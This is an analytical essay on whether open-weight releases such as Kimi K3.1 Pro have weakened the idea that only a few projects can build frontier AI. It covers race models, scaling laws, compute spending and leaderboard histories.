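# Capability diffusion and the few-projects picture of advanced AI: refuted or weakened?

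## What the few-projects picture claimed

The few-projects picture is the assumption that only a handful of organisations or states can build the most advanced AI, and that anyone who wants the technology to turn out well can plan around that handful. It shaped much of the early writing on AI strategy, when the number of serious contenders was a guess, and a good deal of policy still depends on it. If the picture is right, a government can govern advanced AI by regulating a few companies, but otherwise those rules constrain only the companies that comply.

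On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the model's test scores with those of commercial rivals and found that on 3 December it matched where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been 93 days earlier. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and a further $5 billion on short-term computing capacity alone in the third quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). If a rival can get the same thing for free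 by waiting three months, either Anthropic is wasting its money or the money buys something that the download lacks.

### Three early statements

The most extreme version of the picture has only one project. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on whether the frontrunner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world, and how large "the successful project" would be. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought that reaching strong superintelligence some months before everyone else could be enough to permanently prevent rivals from catching up. Many people found this implausible. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased their objection that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, so we should expect something like the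 Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade and steal technology from one another.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several projects to show how their number affects the danger. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

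Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. Against that, it adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), as long as μ is smaller than en. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% chance of disaster and five teams run 80%. (There is an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer.)

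The algebra puts no upper limit on n, and a hundred teams would give 99%. But Armstrong and colleagues drew their graphs for two teams and for five, and they suggested reducing crowding by encouraging teams to merge, which is practical only when there are few teams to persuade. The model also stops when the first team finishes, so a team that finishes three months later has no effect.

The third text, the OpenAI Charter of 2018, is a company's promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to need "substantial resources" and held that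 it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. A promise like this makes sense only if there are few enough contenders to watch and one laboratory's withdrawal would change the race.

OpenAI has since dropped it, as Euronews (2026) reported when the company's chief executive set out new principles in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes one future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and another in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had planned around a small field of contenders. He adds that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone.

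In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom himself considered how openness would affect a race between a few projects. If everyone had the same algorithms, he reasoned, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be able to run AI near the state of the art. The leader could no longer pause for safety work without giving up the lead. In a large enough pool of competitors, at least one would probably press on without adequate safeguards. Bostrom also thought a small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to get a comparable advantage by cornering the world's computing power, which he saw as fairly widely spread. So in 2017 he expected any large, hard-to-share advantage to come mainly from ideas. The figures in Anthropic's filing are a reason to consider money too, and the pressures that weaken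 a financial barrier may differ from those that weaken one based on secrecy.

### Four claims in one

These texts bundle together several claims that could turn out true or false separately. Four of them matter here.

| Claim | Content | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | New levels of capability appear first in a handful of projects. | New levels repeatedly appear first at developers outside any small, stable group. |
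| Exclusion | Everyone else stays unable to reach those levels for long enough to matter. | Outsiders reach each new level before the leaders have gained anything lasting from having it to themselves. |
| Entry cost | Competing at the leading edge takes resources that only a few command. | A developer with a budget that hundreds of organisations could match trains the best model in existence. |
| Leverage | Influencing those few projects is enough to steer the outcome. | Every leading project keeps to the agreed rules, and outsiders still bring about the result the rules exist to prevent. |

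Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against the exclusion claim. It does not weaken the arrival claim, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score first. It also does not settle the entry cost claim, because catching up does not cost the same as leading. A follower can draw on published methods, other people's weights and the answers of stronger models, but a project pursuing a capability that nobody has yet has no stronger model to copy.

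The claim about arrival could also be true if the claim about entry cost were false. If the next big advance were a cheap idea that one laboratory kept secret, new capabilities would still appear there first, though hundreds of organisations could afford to use the idea.

Policy depends on the leverage claim, which is also the hardest to test. Suppose three laboratories are first at everything, and all three refuse to let their models help anyone design a pathogen. If an equally capable model is free to download three months later, and users can train the refusals out of it, the laboratories have delayed that help by only three months. Leverage then seems to fail because exclusion failed. But influence over the three laboratories might still be enough, however fast older models spread, if the decisive events happen within those three months because one laboratory uses its newest model to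 speed up its own research and pulls ahead.

The exclusion claim therefore depends heavily on the phrase "long enough to matter", which means different lengths of time for different actors. Three months may be plenty for a software company to repair its code before attackers get a model that can find the flaws, but it is very little time for a legislature. So people who agree on how long a lead lasts can still disagree about what it is worth, and therefore about exclusion.

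### What it means to have a capability

Developers make a model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, over an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Its cost excludes earlier experiments, so it can be a poor guide to what it takes to become a developer of such models.

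Nearly every statement about who is ahead depends on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and the choice of benchmark can change the answer. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, above Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, chosen to keep the scale constant over the years, which put the model level with Fable 5.1. Both results cover the public frontier, the best models that people outside the laboratories can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

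A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download the trained parameters and run or modify them. Usually, companies instead keep the model on their own servers, and customers send it requests through an API, a connection between their software and the company's. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from full open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most of the famous "open" models are open only in their weights. Some also have licence conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Lambert adds that much of this licensing has never been tested in court.

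An actor can come to have a capability in four ways:

- Build it from scratch, which takes the research staff, the data and the computing power, and leaves the builder able to attempt the next level.
- Copy it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Download it as open weights. The original developer cannot take the model back, or see what the new owner does with it.
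- Rent it through the developer's servers, for as long as the developer is willing to sell.

The same model can move from one of these to another. Moonshot began renting out Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), and made it free to download on 4 November. Moonshot could have cut off any customer during the twelve days before the model became downloadable, but not afterwards.

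Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T" class, or roughly three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, those parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. In practice, many users of a downloadable model will rent access from a company with the hardware, but any company with the hardware can offer it, which isn't true of a closed model.

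### The open releases, 2023 to 2026

The main open-weight releases, mostly from Lambert's timeline, run as follows.

- February 2023: Meta releases LLaMA, the start of its long series of open-weight models.
- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.
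- July 2025: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes open weights of its own, under the name gpt-oss.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, which scored close to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).
- November 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of its training.
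- December 2026: Amazon releases Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, about three months behind the Chinese leader.

By the end of the list, the strongest open models come from China, and OpenAI, which once worried about releasing the weights of GPT-2, has published the weights of some of its models. But every open release whose lag Raschka reports, from Llama 3.1 to Ergo, only matched a score that a closed model had already reached.

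People read this record in three ways. Some think it refutes the few-projects picture, because a few projects can't control a capability that anyone can download within months, and plans that depend on their control will fail. Others think the picture survives at the leading edge, where it always mattered most, because new capabilities still appear first in a few laboratories with budgets that followers cannot match. A third group thinks the picture has only partly weakened. In their view, the claim that a few projects can keep capabilities from others is much weaker, but new capabilities still arrive first in those projects and entry is still expensive. How much leverage remains then depends on whether the danger lies in the newest models or in the ones a few months behind them.

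## The case that open models ended frontier concentration

People who think open models have refuted the few-projects picture tend to reason like this:

1. The methods for building capable models become widely known.
2. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.
4. So several developers, and soon a great many users, have models of similar strength.
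5. So no small group controls the technology, and plans that rely on such control will fail.

Different writers have supplied different steps since 2023, and some steps are much stronger than others.

### Known methods and the failure of restriction

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that the company was losing its edge in AI to open models rather than to OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The memo soon leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the full text, adding that they disagreed with it. (A moat, in business talk, is whatever keeps competitors out.)

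The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists had it running on a laptop and were turning it into chatbots. Their main tool was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which stores the changes to a model's parameters as a product of small matrices. This can make an update several thousand times smaller than one from ordinary retraining, which adjusts billions of parameters. Sernau put the cost of a LoRA update at about $100. People can also build on each other's updates, for example by adding dialogue to a model that someone else has already taught to follow instructions. Sernau thought the barrier to entry had dropped to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He called Google's control over how people used its models "a fiction", because anyone it turned away could use a free one.

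The evidence that open models had ended frontier concentration was weak. Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers trained for $100, matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half of users' comparisons, but that figure counts ties in Koala's favour. The $100 also excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMA, the model Koala was built on. Hobbyists could modify a strong model cheaply, but they still needed someone else to provide it.

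Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. But Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Either the free models were not as good, or customers were paying for more than the model.

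Sernau's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Researchers kept leaving Google for other companies, so he assumed that competitors knew whatever Google knew. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a similar premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models or a ban on open weights. They grant that such policies would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, but they don't think governments could enforce them.

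Many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. A government could watch the data centres where companies train large models, but as training gets cheaper there are more places to watch, and the restrictions have to become more intrusive. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a society that relies on restrictions to keep a capability scarce will have neglected its other defences when the restrictions fail and the weights leak.

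A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck.

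Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since people can download open models or rent closed ones. Some chips also get around the controls. In *Open models recap*, from July 2026, Lambert and Brand suggested that Chinese developers were keeping up so well because they had far more computing power than a generation earlier, partly through smuggling and through chips located in Malaysia. They also thought it very likely that LongCat, a recent Chinese model, was trained only on Chinese chips.

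Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay called the cost of training a state-of-the-art model insignificant for states and well-funded organisations. That premise is now hard to defend given Anthropic's $8.9 billion half-year bill, even allowing for the part that went on serving customers. Their conclusion doesn't depend on it, though. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think restriction would gain a few months at most, and would rather put the effort into defences that work whoever has the model.

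### Diminishing returns to scale

The third step has a formal version. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what happens when one developer's budget grows exponentially and another's never grows at all. They measure models by loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the effect of training compute on loss they use a well-known empirical formula, the Chinchilla scaling law:

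L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is a floor on the loss that more compute cannot lower. Because the exponent is small, multiplying compute by ten reduces the loss above that floor by only about 30%.

Suppose both developers start with $1,000, or about 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every model it ever trains. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Write α for the exponent 0.155 and C₀ for the starting compute, and the difference in loss after t years is

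1070 × C₀^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

This starts at zero, rises while the leader pulls away, and then falls as both developers approach the floor. Write g for the yearly growth from hardware and algorithms together (3.92) and i for the growth in the leader's spending (3.57). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

t = ln[ln(g × i) / ln(g)] / (α × ln(i))

which is about 3.3 years. The gap is then about 0.20. After ten years it has shrunk to about 0.09, although the leader is now spending some $340 million on a model and the follower still $1,000. (An older scaling law with a smaller exponent moves the peak out to about ten years.) Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run, under current methods, perhaps nobody can keep a large advantage just by having more capital.

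Under the same equations, the follower falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After ten years, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after about 5.2 years, so it is almost five years behind, and the lag grows by nearly six months every year. Which gap matters depends on how much a small improvement in loss is worth.

The leader's advantage may matter a lot on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and then suppose that a task requires several correct answers in a row. The more steps the task has, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step job 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes only 13% of the time.

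The model also assumes that algorithmic progress reaches everyone at once, which is the strongest form of the argument's first step. If the leaders keep their best methods secret for a while, the follower's compute grows more slowly and the gap takes longer to close. The model covers only learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and about training a language model on its own output, both of which let it learn things that aren't in the text. They add that in competitive settings a small edge can decide who wins.

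Their data are mixed too. On a harder version of MMLU, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models at any price. But when they held model size fixed, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. The data are therefore better evidence that near-frontier models are becoming cheap to use than that they can be trained with little compute.

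Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, supports the point about use. In August 2025 it reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the test performance of frontier models within a year or less. Someone with a good gaming computer can run these smaller models without asking permission.

### Similar models in many hands

That same month David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered. He said those narratives had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, "the leading models are clustering around similar performance benchmarks". The companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible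 if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. He also said open models could offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces the full post, including his warning that the market might still shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ends.

Leapfrogging is decent evidence that nobody had a self-reinforcing lead in August 2025. It can't rule out a later one, since a race before a take-off looks much like a race with no take-off coming. The bigger problem with using Sacks's post against the few-projects picture is that he counts "5 major American companies", which fits that picture rather well. His post does count against Bostrom's single dominant project.

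The argument that capability has spread from five companies to everyone depends on people doing serious work with open models, and until recently they mostly didn't. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it got in January 2025. They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks (multi-step jobs that a model carries out with software tools) on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

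Token counts measure traffic rather than value, and the comparison is between an August figure and a March one. Still, this is far more use than hobbyists could generate. In his July conversation with Lambert, Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, placed Kimi K3 around OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for coding, a little behind the newest model. He found its code simpler and easier to read, but OpenAI's tool then caught edge cases that it had missed. He said that working with Kimi K3 alone would have slowed him down, but he could still have done the work.

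The best recent comparison of open and closed models comes from the launch of Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model. Amazon (2026) published scores for both kinds, including results on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. In the table below, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are open and the two Claude models are closed.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
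|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
| GDPval-AA (public, professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 90.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 |

On the first two tests, a buyer could reasonably treat the four models as equals, but on the last, the better closed model scores more than three times as high as the better open one. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so the unflattering results deserve some weight. They also fit what we would expect on long tasks, where small differences at each step multiply. The clustering Sacks described does appear on some tests, but the leading models are still ahead on long, unfamiliar tasks.

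Open models are cheap. Amazon rents out Ergo at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. That output price is less than a third of what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the saving per finished task is smaller. On its own coding tasks, Amazon measured an average cost of $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi.

### Who supplies the models, and who can run them

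The main reply to this is that strong open models come from a few well-funded companies, any of which can stop releasing them. Lambert and Brand counted seven or eight Chinese developers, among them Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes GLM. The American developers are Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, the start-up Thinking Machines and, occasionally, OpenAI. The combined list is longer than Sacks's but still short.

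A supplier's policy on open weights can change quickly, as Meta's did. For three years Meta was the best-known Western advocate of open weights. Then in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, with API access only for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) judged even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. In August, Zuckerberg asked in *The Future is for Everyone* whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" and called for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Meta also promised then to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported. It released Muse Spark Open in October but, despite its argument against concentration, kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

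Other companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen models closed while releasing the smaller ones openly, then announced in July 2026 that the next big one would be open, which Lambert called "a big change". Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. MiniMax still releases weights, but under increasingly restrictive licences. Lambert notes that Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold.

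Some suppliers have commercial reasons to keep releasing open models. Lambert mentions the old strategy of commoditising your complements, which means lowering the price of whatever people need in order to use what you sell. Amazon sells computing, so it benefits from a free model that makes companies want more computing. It tuned Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily others could run the model at first.

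Governments could cut off the supply of open models faster than companies could. Lambert warned in a July essay, "6 months to live for open models", that vague federal oversight in the United States could lead to a clash over frontier open models or a ban on them. He includes the essay in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, supports openness for now. He committed to it as a strategy in a July speech, though Lambert found the commitment short on detail.

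If every supplier stopped releasing open models tomorrow, people could keep using and sharing the ones they had already downloaded. They could improve the last release for a while, but would then need a new base model from someone who could afford to train one, just as Sernau's hobbyists had needed LLaMA.

Improving the last release has also become harder. Brand noted that Kimi K3 needs a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load its weights, and he expected further training of it to be "super hard". Ergo's files run from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes depending on numerical precision, by TrustList's figures. Gupta's *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* reports that businesses pay more to host the model themselves. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, can run on desktop computers, but it needs two of Apple's top Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory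 each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In 2023 an enthusiast's laptop could run a model that was nearly the best open one available. Laptops can now run models with last year's capability, while the best open models run in data centres.

Someone who only wants to use a model can do so through an API instead of buying hardware, and at least seven companies offered Muse Spark Open this way on its first day. But hardware costs weaken the claim that control has passed to individuals, because much of it has passed to cloud companies, which a government can find and regulate. A state or a large criminal group could still buy its own servers.

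### What is left of the four claims

The evidence counts most heavily against the exclusion claim. Outsiders reach the leaders' earlier capability levels and do paid work there, and nobody can push them back below those levels. The long-task scores suggest that outsiders reach some levels much later than others, so the claim may still partly hold for the hardest work.

The leverage claim is also weakened, but less than the fifth step implies. Persuading three leading laboratories to hold back a capability may no longer be enough, but persuading those three, about a dozen suppliers of open weights and two governments might be. That is far harder, and possibly hopeless given relations between Washington and Beijing, but it still depends on only a small number of projects.

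The spread of open models barely weakens the claim that a few projects will reach advanced AI first. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI, open models catch up in about half the time they took in the previous one, but a closed laboratory started all three eras so far.

The case has had little support on entry cost since Sernau's $100 updates, and $100 was never the price of building a leading model. In Gundlach and colleagues' equations, the bigger spender stays ahead indefinitely but gets less for its money. When Lambert wondered aloud why Chinese models cost so much less to build, a Moonshot engineer replied that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier.

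## The case that the leading edge still belongs to a few

Followers can build strong models cheaply because the leaders have already done much of the work. People who think the few-projects picture still holds at the leading edge accept this, but they argue that it isn't enough for a follower to take the lead, since the leaders have far more computing power and can use most of the same techniques.

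Anson Ho sets out this argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Ho takes a tenfold gap as typical and asks whether a "compute-poor" developer could make up for it by using its computing more efficiently. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models by training on their outputs. Copying and distillation mainly help it catch up, which makes overtaking easier, but only invention could put it ahead.

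His test is whether a method helps followers more than leaders. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing and a follower has 10, and a new method doubles what each unit can do. If both adopt it, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower can use it, the gap shrinks to fivefold.

### Out-inventing the leaders

A developer short of chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing. A leader may prefer familiar methods, because a failed training run costs it many times more. DeepSeek, the usual example of a developer short of chips, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, which simplifies reinforcement learning by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question.

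Ho still thinks the leaders are more likely to find the next big idea. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes computing power, and AI laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. Some ideas also save proportionally more computing power in bigger training runs, as did the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leaders can also pay more: junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after allowing for the cost of living. And OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

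That last point is weaker than it looks, because Ho grants that someone with few chips might have been able to find the same ideas. If so, the record mostly reflects where the best researchers worked, and they can move.

### Copying the leaders

Methods leak through gossip and job changes, and outsiders can reconstruct some of them from public information. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because a laboratory will put much more effort into an approach that has already worked for someone else.

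Ho gives two examples. The first is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. On proteins from a standard competition, RoseTTAFold's predictions scored an average of 80.3% for how well they matched the true shapes, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21), but he guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient.

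Reasoning models are the second example. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024, and several developers had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which would mean the fastest copier was another rich lab.

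Ideas clearly spread fast, but Ho doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime. In practice, the developer also has to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them the research. The leaders also copy, especially from open models. Ho cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms in the same technology raise their research spending by 10%. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, and it is weak evidence about AI.

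Ho's points about invention and copying are in tension. If the leaders make most of the discoveries, followers have more to copy than leaders do, so copying should pass his test. But his conclusion doesn't require copying to help both groups equally, because a developer that copied all the leaders' methods perfectly would still have only a tenth of their computing power.

Ho finds distillation, the last of the three, the most promising. He guesses, without much confidence, that it shrinks the gap severalfold but doesn't close it. He therefore concludes that developers with little compute "probably can't fully make up" for their disadvantage.

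Ho calls his evidence "pretty limited" and says a big algorithmic breakthrough could prove him wrong. The computing gap could also narrow, because Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and in the long run China may make enough of its own. Ho doubts the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, though. Leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the computing gap stayed the same. And some followers may not be trying to build the most capable models, since there is a good market for cheap ones.

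### What DeepSeek's critics got right

Earlier versions of this argument appeared in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17%, and many people had concluded that computing power mattered less than they had thought.

*DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, by Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, pointed out that cheaper training has two effects. More developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), but a company with a large cluster can use the same savings to build a stronger model (the performance effect). Heim and Huang were glad that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips rather than 200,000 of the newer B200s. Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* that DeepSeek's advances therefore made computing power more important.

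DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said something similar about his own company. He estimated that it needed four times the computing, twice as much because its training was less efficient and twice again because it got less out of its data. He said the problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that DeepSeek, the best-known case of doing more with fewer chips, may have become efficient partly because it had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export controls began.

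Dario Amodei made the same argument that January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had a stake in the conclusion. He supposed that $10 million buys a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks and $100 million buys one that solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency would halve both prices. But he argued that smarter models are so valuable to companies that they would spend the same amount and get a better model. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, which made V3's low cost unsurprising.

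He also made two predictions. One was that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Spending has reached that scale on schedule. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

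Amodei's other prediction has done badly. He thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as everyone spent more, but the followers kept up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. R1 was three points below the record in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was five points below it in July 2026, after the record had risen by twenty points.

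Heim and Huang expected export controls to hurt once Chinese companies had to expand or replace their data centres, and on chips they seem to have been right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Their total, roughly a million H100-equivalents, was less than OpenAI alone was using. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Chinese models have not fallen behind to nearly the same degree.

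### Who has held the lead

From March 2023 to June 2026, 18 models in turn held the highest ECI score among released models. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year and that o1 had the next longest lead, at a little over three months. All 18 models came from three American companies: OpenAI made 13, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. In November 2026 the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

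The table below shows selected developers' best scores up to 2 August 2026, from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
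| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 |
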